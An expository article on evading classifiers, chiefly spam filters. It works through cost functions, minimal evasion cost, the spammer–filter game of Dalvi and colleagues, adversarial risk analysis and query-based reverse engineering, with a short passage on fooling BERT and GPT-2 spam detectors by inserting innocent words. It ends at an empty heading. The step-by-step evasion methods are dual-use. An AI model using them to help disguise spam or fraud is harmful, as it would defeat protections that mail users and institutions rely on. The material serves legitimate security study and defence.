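# Changing Features to Evade a Classifier: Spam Filters, Scoring Rules and the Cloaking of Personal Data

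## How changing inputs can defeat a classifier, and what it costs

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into classes. Mail providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, lenders use them to accept or refuse applicants, and antivirus companies use them to detect malicious programs. Other classifiers predict a person's politics or personality from their online activity. Developers usually obtain the rule by machine learning. They collect past examples whose correct class they know, fit the rule to those examples, and apply it to new inputs.

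Someone who dislikes a classifier's decision can try to change the input. A spam sender can drop a telltale word, an applicant can pay off a credit card, and a social media user can hide some past activity. Researchers call this *evasion*, which means changing an input after training so that the classifier puts it in a different class. The term comes from computer security, but the person evading may be a fraudster, an ordinary applicant or someone protecting their privacy. All of them face much the same problem of finding the lowest-cost change that reverses the decision. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, and Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, formulated this problem mathematically while studying spam, by assigning a cost to each change to the input.

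### Features, weights and the gap

A classifier works on *features*, which are measured properties of the input: whether a certain word occurs in a message, how much a borrower owes, whether a user has Liked a page. A yes/no feature has the value 1 or 0. A *linear classifier* multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results into a score, and compares the score with a threshold. If $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight, then

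$$\text{score}(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n.$$

Under Lowd and Meek's convention, the classifier flags an input if its score is above the threshold $T$ and passes it otherwise. Positive weights count towards flagging and negative weights count against it. Many spam filters of the early 2000s had this linear form. Naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class, is linear when its probabilities are expressed as log-odds. Logistic regression is also linear, but its training fits all the weights jointly.

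The *gap* is the distance between an input's score and the threshold, $|\text{score}(x) - T|$. To get a flagged input through, a person must lower its score by at least the gap. Because the score is a sum, each change to a feature moves it by a fixed amount, whatever else the person changes. For example, removing a word of weight 2 lowers the score of any message containing it by 2. Anyone who knows the weights can therefore calculate the combined effect of several changes before making them.

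Evasion changes the input and leaves the classifier's weights and threshold fixed. A person who can add examples to the training data can change the weights instead. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), calls this *poisoning* in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and places it at the training stage and evasion at the deployment stage. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, made the same distinction. In his experiments on SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter, an attacker who controlled only 1 per cent of the training messages could make the filter unusable. The attack messages were full of dictionary words, so the trained filter treated ordinary vocabulary as a sign of spam and blocked legitimate mail.

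Evading a filter is harder to distinguish from changing its training data when the filter retrains on the mail it receives. A message written to get past the current filter may then become a training example for the next version.

### A worked example

Suppose a spam filter has five features, each recording whether a particular word occurs in the message, and a threshold of 4. A message contains the first four words but not the fifth.

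| Word | Weight | In the message? | Possible change | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | yes | remove it | 3 |
| Second | 2 | yes | remove it | 2 |
| Third | 1.5 | yes | remove it | 1.5 |
| Fourth | 1 | yes | remove it | 1 |
| Fifth | −2 | no | add it | 2 |

The score is 3 + 2 + 1.5 + 1 = 7.5, so the filter flags the message, and the gap is 3.5. Adding the fifth word, which is typical of legitimate mail, helps the sender as much as deleting the second.

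The lowest-cost plan depends on the *cost function*, the rule that assigns each change a cost to the person who makes it, in money, effort or lost usefulness. The simplest cost function assigns a cost of 1 to every change. No single change lowers the score by more than 3, which is not enough, but removing the first and second words brings the score down to 2.5. The *minimal evasion cost*, the lowest cost of reversing the decision, is therefore 2. Seven of the ten possible pairs of changes work, though two of the seven succeed only because a score of exactly 4 passes. When every change has the same cost, the sender can find a lowest-cost plan by choosing the changes that lower the score most, in order, until the total reduction reaches the gap.

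Now suppose the first word is the name of the product on sale. Lowd and Meek observed that removing a product's name would probably hurt a spam message more than removing most other words, since the sender still has to sell something. Let that removal cost 5, and leave the other four changes at 1 each. Removing the first word does not close the gap by itself, so any plan that includes it now costs at least 6. The sender does better to remove the second word and add the fifth. That lowers the score by 4, to 3.5, at a cost of 2. (Removing the third word together with either of those changes also costs 2, but it leaves the score exactly on the threshold with no margin for error.)

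So the minimal evasion cost is still 2, even though the cost of removing the most incriminating word has risen fivefold. A large weight on a feature that is hard to change gives the filter's owner little protection if people can close the gap by changing easier features with smaller weights.

### How the cost function decides the form of the answer

Words are either there or not. Other features vary continuously, such as a borrower's debt or the brightness of a pixel, and then the cheapest change can look quite different. Suppose first that each unit of change in feature $i$ costs a fixed amount $a_i$. This is what Lowd and Meek called a linear cost function:

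$$\text{cost} = \sum_i a_i\,|x'_i - x_i|,$$

where $x$ is the original input and $x'$ the altered one. One unit of cost spent on feature $i$ moves the score by $|w_i|/a_i$. Money spent on any feature other than the one with the highest ratio of weight to cost buys less movement, so the cheapest plan changes that one feature and leaves the rest alone. The minimal evasion cost is the gap divided by the best ratio.

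If the five features of the example were continuous and each cost 1 per unit to change, the person would lower the first by 3.5/3, or about 1.17 units, and leave the others unchanged. If the first feature instead cost 5 per unit, its ratio would drop to 0.6. The second and fifth features, with ratios of 2, would then be the best ones to change, and changing either by 1.75 units would close the gap.

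Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, prove a matching result for people who face an acceptance rule and incur a cost only when they increase their features. Anyone who changes their features increases only the single most cost-effective one, and only enough to reach the acceptance boundary. The paper assumes that this feature can be increased as far as necessary. If it has a limit, a person may reach that limit before the boundary and have to increase the next most cost-effective feature as well.

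Euclidean cost leads to the opposite behaviour. Here the cost is the straight-line distance between the old and new inputs, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Squaring makes one large change dearer than several small ones, so the cheapest plan spreads the work over every feature that has a weight. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the solution in closed form. For a flagged input it is

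$$x' - x = -\frac{\text{gap}}{\|w\|^2}\,w, \qquad \text{minimal cost} = \frac{\text{gap}}{\|w\|},$$

where $\|w\|$ is the length of the weight vector. Geometrically, the person moves along the weight vector, which is the shortest route to the boundary. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (2022) has the same distance as the price a user pays to flip a decision.

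In the example, the squared weights sum to 20.25, so the weight vector has length 4.5 and the minimal cost is 3.5/4.5, about 0.78. The first feature falls by 0.52 and the fourth by 0.17, while the fifth rises by 0.35. If the cost were instead the largest change to any one feature, the best plan would shift all five by the same amount, which is the gap divided by the sum of the absolute weights, or 3.5/9.5, about 0.37.

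Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues adapted the formula for linear classifiers to neural networks, which are not linear. Their method replaces the network near the current input with a linear approximation, takes the step the formula gives, and repeats until the label changes. It then enlarges the total change by 2 per cent to make sure the input crosses the boundary. The method does not guarantee the smallest possible change, but on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the changes averaged about 0.2 per cent of the image's length, with the image treated as a vector of pixel values.

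### Yes/no features and the knapsack problem

Nobody can remove 0.52 of a word. When features are yes/no and the changes have unequal costs, the person has to pick a set of whole changes. Write $g_i$ for the amount by which change $i$ lowers the score, $c_i$ for its cost, and $z_i$ for the choice, 1 to make the change and 0 to leave it. The problem is then

$$\min \sum_i c_i z_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i g_i z_i \ge \text{gap}, \quad z_i \in \{0,1\}.$$

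This is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing among indivisible objects that each have a value and a weight. The usual goal is to get the most value within a weight limit. The evader instead needs to reach a required total value with the least weight.

Starting with the change that has the highest ratio of score reduction to cost, which is right for continuous features, can now fail. Suppose the score must fall by 3. One available change lowers it by 2 at a cost of 1, and another lowers it by 3 at a cost of 1.6. The ratios are 2 and 1.875, so a person following the rule makes the first change, is still 1 short, and has to make the second as well, for a total cost of 2.6. The second change alone would have been enough, at a cost of 1.6. Dropping superfluous changes at the end would fix this case, but not every case.

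Dalvi and colleagues wrote the spam sender's problem in this form and showed that it is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large instance exactly in a reasonable time. This gives the owner of a classifier little protection, because the best-ratio rule exceeds the minimum cost by at most the cost of the last change it adds. It therefore comes close to the minimum whenever each change costs little compared with the total. *On Approximating (Sparse) Covering Integer Programs* (2018) relies on this property for its fast algorithm. For cases where a single change makes up much of the total cost, *Approximation Algorithms for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation and Stochastic Submodular Set Cover* (2013) describes several methods that never cost more than twice the minimum, and notes that others can come as close to the minimum as desired.

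Dalvi and colleagues got around the difficulty by rounding the effects on the score to whole units and building a table of the least burdensome way to lower the score by one unit, two units and so on, adding one feature at a time. The computation grows with the size of the gap multiplied by the number of possible feature values, which is manageable for an email. Finer rounding brings the answer as close to exact as the sender wants.

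### Four questions about any case of evasion

In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vorobeychik (2023) argues that malware authors, spam senders and college applicants face essentially the same optimisation problem. A lender faces it too when practising *algorithmic recourse*, which means telling refused applicants the smallest change that would get them accepted. These cases differ in who changes the input, what they know of the model, what they give up by changing it, and whether the model's owner can respond.

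Whether evasion is bad depends partly on who does it. Some evaders are fraudsters. NIST reports that ID.me, a face-recognition service that US state agencies used to check identities, found more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to claim unemployment benefits by fooling its checks with masks, deepfakes or other people's pictures. By contrast, an applicant who takes a course to reach an admissions threshold may become a better student. And a Facebook user who hides Likes from a model that predicts personal traits is evading a prediction about themselves.

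Whether a person can calculate the minimal evasion cost depends on what they know about the classifier. NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the model, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing and may only be able to submit inputs and see the results. Other people fall in between and know, for example, the features but not the weights. Owners can keep a rule secret, but *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) starts from the premise that people will try to adapt to it anyway. Their methods may be crude. Among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it, simply by cropping, masking or blurring images. A person without full knowledge will usually exceed the minimal evasion cost, so it is best read as a floor.

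That floor is only as reliable as the cost function behind it, and Vorobeychik says the cost functions in common use are all highly stylised. Security researchers have tended to count changes or measure Euclidean distance, while those who study applicants prefer linear costs because they keep the mathematics simple. He finds little sign that either group based its choice on what real people can do. Some features cannot be changed at all, which amounts to an infinite cost, and a malware author who removes the malicious code evades the detector but gains nothing by it. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models people as changing their features only if the cost is less than what they gain from the better decision. A spam sender who gains 1.5 from a delivered message would therefore not make the changes in the worked example, which cost 2.

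Some owners never learn that anyone has adapted, some retrain once evasion becomes a nuisance, and some plan for it when they choose the rule. Barreno treats the contest as a game that the two sides may play once or many times, and each can use what earlier rounds revealed. A response usually has drawbacks of its own. If the owner of the five-word filter lowers the threshold from 4 to 3, the gap grows to 4.5, and a sender who wants to keep the product's name must make three changes instead of two. But the filter also starts flagging every honest message that scores above 3 and no higher than 4.

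## Spam senders who know the filter's weights

By early 2003 spam senders were padding their messages with words common in ordinary mail. Statistical filters scored an email by its words, so a sender could try to outweigh "mortgage" with more innocent ones. In *The Spammer's Compendium*, Graham-Cumming (2003) described tricks he had come across while developing POPFile, a free spam filter. Some senders wrote the extra words in white on a white background. One hid a news report about Iraq inside an invalid HTML tag, which mail programs do not display. Another put a passage about renting out farms in the plain-text part of an email and a mortgage advertisement in the HTML part.

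Senders also disguised words that marked their messages as spam, for instance by writing "v.ia.g.ra". *"In vivo" spam filtering* (Fawcett, 2003) reported that some filters then stripped out the punctuation and counted it as further evidence of spam.

Padding often failed because senders picked the wrong words. Graham pointed out in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that random dictionary words are about as likely to occur in spam as in legitimate mail, so they barely change the score. When Graham-Cumming tested spam padded with random words against POPFile, only 0.04 per cent of it got through, according to his later review, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). Graham had argued in 2002 that the words that would work are ones like the names of a recipient's friends, which differ from person to person and which spammers cannot find out.

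Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the sender knows every weight in the filter. Few real senders do, but the assumption gives the worst case for the filter's owner and lets both sides calculate their best move.

### The game between the sender and the filter's owner

The game has two players. The sender may alter spam before sending it, and nobody alters legitimate mail. The owner chooses the filter. Each outcome has a value to each player, and Dalvi and colleagues used these values in their experiments:

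| Outcome | Value to the owner | Value to the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks spam | 1 | 0 |
| Filter delivers spam | −1 | 20 |
| Filter delivers legitimate mail | 1 | 0 |
| Filter blocks legitimate mail | −10, −100 or −1,000 | 0 |

The owner's penalty for a false alarm is large because a lost message can matter far more than an unwanted one. The sender also pays for each change to a message. (The framework lets the owner pay for measuring features too, but in spam filtering that cost is negligible, so the experiments left it out.)

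Both players know all of these values, the cost of every change, and the weights of the trained filter. Dalvi and colleagues admitted that this is unlikely in practice, but they thought each side could roughly guess the other's position.

Game theorists would normally look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies such that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In this game, there are generally too many strategies to find one. Even if a filter checks only whether each of five words is present, there are 32 different messages and more than four billion ways of sorting them into spam and legitimate mail. Dalvi and colleagues therefore let the players take turns. The owner first trains an ordinary filter on unaltered mail. The sender then plays a *best response* to it, the changes that leave the sender best off after costs. Finally, the owner plays a best response to the sender.

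### Naive Bayes as a sum of log-odds

The ordinary filter is naive Bayes. It estimates how probable each word is in spam and in legitimate mail by counting past messages. Because it treats the words as independent within each class, the probability of a whole message is a product of word probabilities. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{legit}\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid \text{legit})}.$$

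The left-hand side is the message's score. The first term on the right reflects how common spam is overall, and each feature adds its own contribution.

If a word occurs in 2 per cent of spam and 20 per cent of legitimate messages, its presence contributes ln(0.02/0.20), or −2.3, to a message's score, and its absence contributes ln(0.98/0.80), or 0.2. Adding the word to a message therefore lowers the score by about 2.5.

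The threshold depends on the values the owner assigns to each outcome. With a false-alarm penalty of 10, blocking a message is worthwhile only if the odds that it is spam exceed (1 + 10)/(1 + 1), which is 5.5 to 1, or a probability of about 85 per cent. A penalty of 100 raises the required probability to 98 per cent, and a penalty of 1,000 to 99.8 per cent. On the log scale, the threshold rises from 1.7 to 3.9 to 6.2. Each step reduces the gap for every spam message by more than 2, so an owner who is more careful with legitimate mail also makes evasion easier.

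### The cheapest camouflage

The sender now has to close the gap at the least cost. The knapsack problem of the previous section covers features with only one possible change. Dalvi and colleagues wrote a slightly more general version, because a sender who replaces a word may have several synonyms to choose from. Let $\delta_{i,v}$ be 1 if the sender changes feature $i$ to the value $v$, and 0 otherwise. Let $W_{i,v}$ be the cost of that change and $g_{i,v}$ the amount by which it lowers the score. The sender's problem is the integer program

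$$\min \sum_i\sum_v W_{i,v}\,\delta_{i,v} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i\sum_v g_{i,v}\,\delta_{i,v} \ge \text{gap}, \quad \sum_v \delta_{i,v}\le 1, \quad \delta_{i,v}\in\{0,1\}.$$

The second constraint stops the sender from giving one feature two values at once. Dalvi and colleagues called the message that solves the program the *minimum cost camouflage* of the original. The cost of changing the original into this message is the minimal evasion cost.

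Suppose a message has a gap of 5, adding any word costs 1, and the three most useful words lower the score by 2, 1.8 and 1.5. Two words lower it by at most 3.8, which is too little. All three lower it by 5.3, so the minimal evasion cost is 3. Delivery is worth 20 to the sender, who adds the words for a net gain of 17.

Unequal costs call for the table of partial solutions mentioned earlier, a technique known as dynamic programming. With the effects on the score rounded to whole units, let $M(i,w)$ be the least cost of lowering the score by $w$ units using only the first $i$ features. Then

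$$M(i,w) = \min\Big\{M(i-1,w),\ \min_v\big[W_{i,v} + M(i-1,\,w-g_{i,v})\big]\Big\}.$$

The first option keeps feature $i$ as it is, and the second changes it and leaves the rest of the reduction to the earlier features. The cost is zero once $w$ is zero or less, and infinite if some reduction is still needed but no features remain.

In tenths of a point, the example has a gap of 50 and words worth 20, 18 and 15. The first two words total only 38, so the plan must include the third, which leaves a gap of 35. The first word is worth only 20, so the plan must also include the second, which leaves 17. The first word covers that, and the total cost is 3, as before.

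Finally, the sender compares the minimal evasion cost with the gain, altering the message only if the cost is below 20 and otherwise sending it unchanged. If no change lowers the score by more than 2 per unit of cost, a message with a gap above 40 would cost more than 20 to disguise, so the sender can skip the search and send it unchanged.

### A filter that allows for altered spam

The owner moves next, knowing exactly how the sender will behave. Of the probabilities that naive Bayes uses, the sender's changes affect only one, the probability that a spam message looks like the message just received. Write $A(x)$ for what the sender sends when starting from spam message $x$. The corrected probability of receiving $x'$ is

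$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x\mid\text{spam}),$$

the combined probability of all the spam messages that the sender would send in exactly this form. For each incoming message, the adversary-aware filter does the following:

1. It estimates the probability that a legitimate message would look like this one, just as naive Bayes does.
2. It checks whether a sender who started with this very message would have sent it unchanged. That is the case if the ordinary filter would let it through, or if disguising it would cost 20 or more. If so, the filter counts the ordinary probability of the message among spam. If not, it counts zero.
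3. It searches for other spam messages that the sender would have altered into this one, and adds their probabilities.
4. It combines these figures with the overall shares of spam and legitimate mail, and picks the decision with the higher expected value for the owner.

Many originals could lie behind a message, so Dalvi and colleagues narrowed the search in the third step by observing that an optimal camouflage contains no unnecessary changes. Undoing any one change must therefore push the score back over the threshold. The filter can try undoing possible changes one at a time and keep those that have this effect. Dalvi and colleagues also proved that if the sender would turn an original into $x'$, the sender would also turn any version with only some of the changes made into $x'$. The versions that differ from $x'$ by a single change therefore give a lower bound on the sum, and in their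 experiments this bound worked well enough to use on its own.

The effect can be large. After the sender adds the three words in the example, the message scores 0.3 below the threshold. Suppose each word occurs in 2 per cent of spam. A spam message without one of them is then 0.98/0.02, or 49, times as probable as the same message with it. The three versions that each lack one word add 147 times the original probability, for a total of 148 times. That raises the score by ln 148, or about 5, which puts the message 4.7 above the threshold. A legitimate message with the same words would get the same score.

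Oddly, the formula also makes the aware filter deliver blatant spam that the sender could easily have disguised but didn't. The second step counts zero, because a rational sender would have disguised the message. The third step also counts zero, because no sender would turn a message into one that the ordinary filter blocks. The aware filter therefore assigns the message no chance of being spam.

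### The Ling-Spam experiment

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list. They simulated three kinds of sender. The first could add words at a cost of 1 each. The second had a cost of 0.1 per added character, representing bandwidth, so adding 200 characters cancelled the gain of 20. The third could only replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, at a cost of 1 per replacement.

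The table gives the number of spam messages, out of 481, that each filter missed at each false-alarm penalty.

| Filter and sender | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, unaltered spam | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Ordinary filter, added words | 481 | 481 | 481 |
| Aware filter, added words | 93 | 123 | 164 |
| Ordinary filter, added length | 477 | 477 | 477 |
| Aware filter, added length | 94 | 124 | 165 |
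| Ordinary filter, synonyms | 408 | 413 | 414 |
| Aware filter, synonyms | 164 | 196 | 229 |

At the lowest penalty, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages when they were unaltered, and all of them once the sender could add words. The aware filter reduced that to 93. It did no better because the sender had no reason to alter spam that already passed, so those messages showed no signs of tampering.

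Swapping in synonyms was harder for the spammer than adding words, because many words have few synonyms or none, and the ordinary filter still caught 73 messages. It was also harder for the aware filter to counter. That filter missed 164 messages, about 70 more than the ordinary filter had missed before any tampering. One likely reason is that added words leave stronger evidence. A rare word is much more likely to be absent from a spam message than present, which explains the factor of 49. With synonyms, the filter compares the frequencies of two words, which may differ much less.

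The aware filter also blocked fewer legitimate messages. The ordinary filter blocked one or two at each penalty, while the aware filter blocked only one in total, in the synonym test at the lowest penalty. The difference comes from the odd rule about blatant spam, which makes the aware filter deliver a legitimate message that looks like spam any sender would have disguised.

On a second collection of 789 spam and 642 legitimate messages, the ordinary filter did so badly against altered spam that its average value to the owner fell below zero. The aware filter still caught a large share of the spam.

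These strong results come from a narrow test. The simulated sender followed exactly the strategy that the designers had built into the aware filter, with the same costs and gain. Ling-Spam is also an unusual mailbox. Fawcett noted that some researchers doubted whether mailing-list messages resemble most people's email, and a list about one academic subject gives a sender an especially clear set of innocent words.

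### What happens when the sender adapts again

The sender in this experiment believes that the filter is ordinary naive Bayes. A sender who knew about the aware filter could exploit the way it searches for originals. Suppose the example has two more innocent words, worth 1.4 and 1.3. Adding all five words lowers the score by 8 and leaves the message 3 below the threshold. Removing any one of them no longer brings the score back above the threshold, so the aware filter finds no sign that the sender added them. The message gets through unless something else in it looks suspicious. The two extra words raise the sender's cost from 3 to 5, against a gain of 20.

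Dalvi and colleagues did not solve the game for a sender this well informed, but they simulated a repeated game in which both sides kept adapting. After each round, the sender trained a new naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions and altered the next batch of spam to evade that model. The owner then built a new aware filter around the same model. The aware filter did better than the ordinary one in every round, but in the added-words version the owner's average result alternated between two values without settling.

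The cause was a cycle in the innocent words the sender used. The sender packs one round's spam with the most innocent words available. A model trained on that round's mail no longer scores those words as innocent, because they are common in spam, so the sender switches to others. The old words then become rare in spam again, the next model scores them as innocent, and the sender goes back to them. Each model was trained only on the latest round. A filter also trained on older mail might take longer to score the old words as innocent again and so damp the cycle.

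Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, objected that Dalvi and colleagues had computed only a best response, with each player adapting once. They looked for the Nash equilibria instead, and changed the attacker's payoff to make this manageable. In their game the attacker receives a reward $R(v)$ for choosing the behaviour $v$, whether or not the defender detects it, and loses a fixed amount $c_d$ if detected. A malicious app, for example, may earn money before the app store removes it.

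They found that the defender has to choose the rule at random. Each rule in the mix flags behaviour whose reward to the attacker exceeds some threshold, and the threshold varies from one rule to the next. The attacker, in turn, imitates ordinary users, but only in the kinds of behaviour that pay best. Randomness helps because an attacker who faces a fixed threshold can always stop just short of it. (In this game both sides choose at once; in other models the defender commits to a rule first.)

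The solution still requires the defender to know what each attack is worth to the attacker. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) relaxes that requirement. It finds that threshold rules with few parameters remain optimal when the defender is unsure of the attacker's payoff, and that the defender can learn good values for them from feedback.

### Replacing full knowledge with estimates

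*Adversarial risk analysis* addresses the knowledge assumption more directly. It is used to advise only one side, and it treats the opponent's choice as uncertain. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) applied it to the game of Dalvi and colleagues in *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach*, arguing that people in a security contest hide their costs and aims from each other.

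Their filter also adds up the spam messages that could lie behind the one received. But where Dalvi and colleagues counted each candidate fully or not at all, Naveiro and colleagues weight it by the probability that the sender would have altered it in this way. The filter blocks $x'$ if

$$\sum_x P(\text{sender turns } x \text{ into } x')\;P(x\mid\text{spam}) > t,$$

where $t$ depends on the owner's values and on how probable $x'$ is as legitimate mail.

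To estimate the weights, the owner writes down a range of plausible values for the sender's gain, costs, willingness to take risks and expectation of being caught. A program draws one set of values at random, works out the sender's best change, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the best change turns $x$ into $x'$ in 300 of the draws, the weight for that change is 0.3.

Naveiro and colleagues tested the method on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, with 54 words as features. Their sender could add at most one word. The new filter was more than 90 per cent accurate against this sender. It also outperformed ordinary naive Bayes on unaltered mail, mostly because it raised fewer false alarms. As with the earlier aware filter, that advantage depends on senders rarely leaving spam unaltered.

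Naveiro and colleagues then varied how likely the sender thought the filter was to block a given message, so that the sender departed from the owner's assumptions. Their filter and one built on full knowledge did about equally well when the departures were small. When the departures were large, the full-knowledge filter lost accuracy, while theirs stayed above 87 per cent throughout. Their filter did somewhat worse when it allowed for more uncertainty than there was.

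The test varied only that one belief. The owner's estimates of the sender's gain and costs were centred on the true values, and the owner knew that the sender could only add words. The model does not cover a sender who instead breaks up words with punctuation.

The method can also be slow. If a sender may change any of 54 words, each message could have come from about 18 million billion originals. Limiting the sender to one added word cuts that number to at most 55. Naveiro and colleagues suggested sampling the candidates when there are too many to check.

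The 2018 method needs a classifier that, like naive Bayes, models how probable each message is within each class. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) removes that restriction. Its program draws possible originals at random, simulates what an attacker would do to each, and keeps those whose altered versions match or closely resemble the message received. It then classifies the originals it kept and averages the results. The method works with any classifier that outputs probabilities, including logistic regression and neural networks. For large neural networks, the paper simulates attacks during training instead and trains the classifier on them.

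### Added words and synonyms against newer filters

Neural networks use word order and context, so a sender can no longer add up fixed word weights, but some of the old tricks still work. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, attacked six neural filters trained on emails from the Enron corpus. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the filters' accuracy by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points, far less than the damage in the 2004 experiment.

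The small loss is weak evidence that the filters were robust. Hotoğlu and colleagues noted that many of the words they selected had no synonym, so the messages hardly changed. When they replaced the words with tokens that the filters did not recognise, the accuracy of two of the six filters fell from above 97 per cent to 55 per cent. Their attack also did not search for the best set of replacements, unlike the sender in Dalvi and colleagues' work. In 2003, Graham thought that rewriting spam in innocent language was the approach most likely to succeed, but that it "would take AI to do that". Hotoğlu and colleagues now count AI-written spam among the main threats to filters.

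In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) also used Ling-Spam to test two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, which they had trained further to recognise spam. They added 23 words typical of the linguistics list, such as "phonetic", "grammar" and "workshop". Both models missed every spam message when the words were at the start, and between 4 and 10 per cent when the words were at the end.

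Tang and Li attribute the difference to the way language models use early text to interpret what follows, but a simpler explanation is that they cut every message to its first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). Twenty-three words at the start, several of them rare enough to be split into pieces, would fill most or all of that space, so the models may have seen almost none of the spam. Words at the end of a long message would mostly have been cut off.

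When Tang and Li placed the words after the first sentence, leaving some of the original message visible, the models missed between 31 and 47 per cent of the spam. They found the words without using either model's weights, by attacking a simpler classifier of their own that was trained on the same collection of mail.

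## Spam senders who can only test the filter

A spam sender rarely knows a filter's weights, but anyone can open an account with a public mail provider, send test messages to it and see which ones the filter blocks. Lowd and Meek asked how close a sender could come to the minimal evasion cost with such tests. Each test is a *membership query*, in which the sender submits an input and learns only its class.

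In Lowd and Meek's model, the sender starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers. The sender also knows which features the filter uses and the penalty for each change. Lowd and Meek called the task *adversarial classifier reverse engineering*. They considered a type of classifier learnable if some method always finds an evading input with the lowest penalty using a polynomial number of queries, one that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem (the number of features and the digits needed to write down the weights and the two starting messages). Testing every combination of words would take far too long, since even 50 words allow about a million billion combinations. Where finding the exact minimum was impractical, Lowd and Meek accepted a penalty within a fixed multiple of it.

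The sender needs to find one suitable message that passes the filter, which doesn't require reconstructing the whole classifier. Researchers usually judge a copy of a model by how often it agrees with the original, but here only how well that one message suits the sender matters. If every delivered message suited the sender equally well, the sender could use the legitimate message already in hand without making any queries.

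### Measuring weights one feature at a time

When features vary continuously, the sender can recover the weights almost exactly. Take the five-feature filter from the first section again, with weights 3, 2, 1.5, 1 and −2 and a threshold of 4, and let each feature take any value, even a negative one. The spam has the values (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and the legitimate message (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). A sender who knows none of the weights can proceed as follows:

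1. Turn the spam into the legitimate message one feature at a time, testing after each step. With the first feature at 0, the filter still blocks the message. With the second at 0 as well, it delivers it. The last two messages differ only in the second feature, so that feature must have a positive weight.
2. Adjust the second feature by repeated halving until the message sits almost exactly on the threshold, which happens at a value of 0.75. Then lower the feature by one more unit, to −0.25. Raising it by one unit would now bring the message back to the threshold.
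3. Find how far each of the other features must move to do the same. The first must rise by 0.67, so its weight is 1/0.67, or 1.5, times that of the second. The third must rise by 1.33 and the fourth by 2, which gives 0.75 and 0.5. The fifth must fall by 1, which gives −1.
4. Return to the original spam and change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, again using halving to find how far it has to move. If all changes cost the same per unit, that is the first feature, which must fall by 1.17.

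A sender who knew the weights would have made the same change. The sender learns only the relative weights from the queries, but these are enough because multiplying every weight and the threshold by the same positive number changes no decision.

Halving always leaves a small error, so the sender may pick a slightly worse feature or move it slightly too far. Lowd and Meek proved that the cost still stays within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, for any ε the sender chooses. Each query halves the remaining uncertainty, so measuring a weight a thousand times more precisely takes only about ten more queries.

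### Swapping two changes for one

A word is either in a message or not, so a sender cannot measure its weight by adding a little more of it. Lowd and Meek showed that even finding out whether a word can ever affect the decision is NP-complete. Suppose one word has a weight of 0.5, all the others have whole-number weights, and the threshold is a whole number $t$. Adding the first word changes the decision only if the other words in the message add up to exactly $t$. To find out whether that can happen, the sender would have to solve the subset-sum problem, a standard NP-complete problem that asks whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a given total.

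Fortunately for the sender, a cheap disguise does not require this knowledge. The sender can begin with the legitimate message and treat it as a heavily altered version of the spam, counting every word on which the two differ as one change. Two moves then bring the message closer to the original spam:

- undo one change, if the filter still delivers the message;
- undo two changes and make one new change instead, if the filter still delivers the message.

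Each move reduces the number of changes by one, and the sender stops when neither move works. If all changes count equally, the result never has more than twice the minimum number of changes.

To see why, suppose the sender has stopped with more than twice as many changes as the shortest plan. Let $r$ be the fall in score still needed after the changes that both plans share. If the shortest plan has $m$ other changes, they lower the score by at least $r$ together, so the best of them lowers it by at least $r/m$. The sender has more than $2m$ other changes. Since the sender could not undo any one of them, any $2m$ of them must together lower the score by less than $r$. If those $2m$ changes are split into $m$ pairs, at least one pair lowers the score by less than $r/m$. The sender could have replaced that pair with the best change from the shortest plan, so the search would not have stopped.

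However, the search can stop before it finds the smallest set of changes. Suppose the score has to fall by 6, two words each lower it by 3, and three other words each lower it by 2. A sender who has found the three weaker words cannot drop any of them, and replacing two of them with one stronger word would bring the total reduction down to 5. The search therefore ends with three changes, although the two stronger words would have been enough.

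The guarantee also depends on every change being equally bad for the sender. If removing the product's name is five times as bad as any other change, a swap that introduces that removal leaves the sender with a worse message.

### The Hotmail experiment

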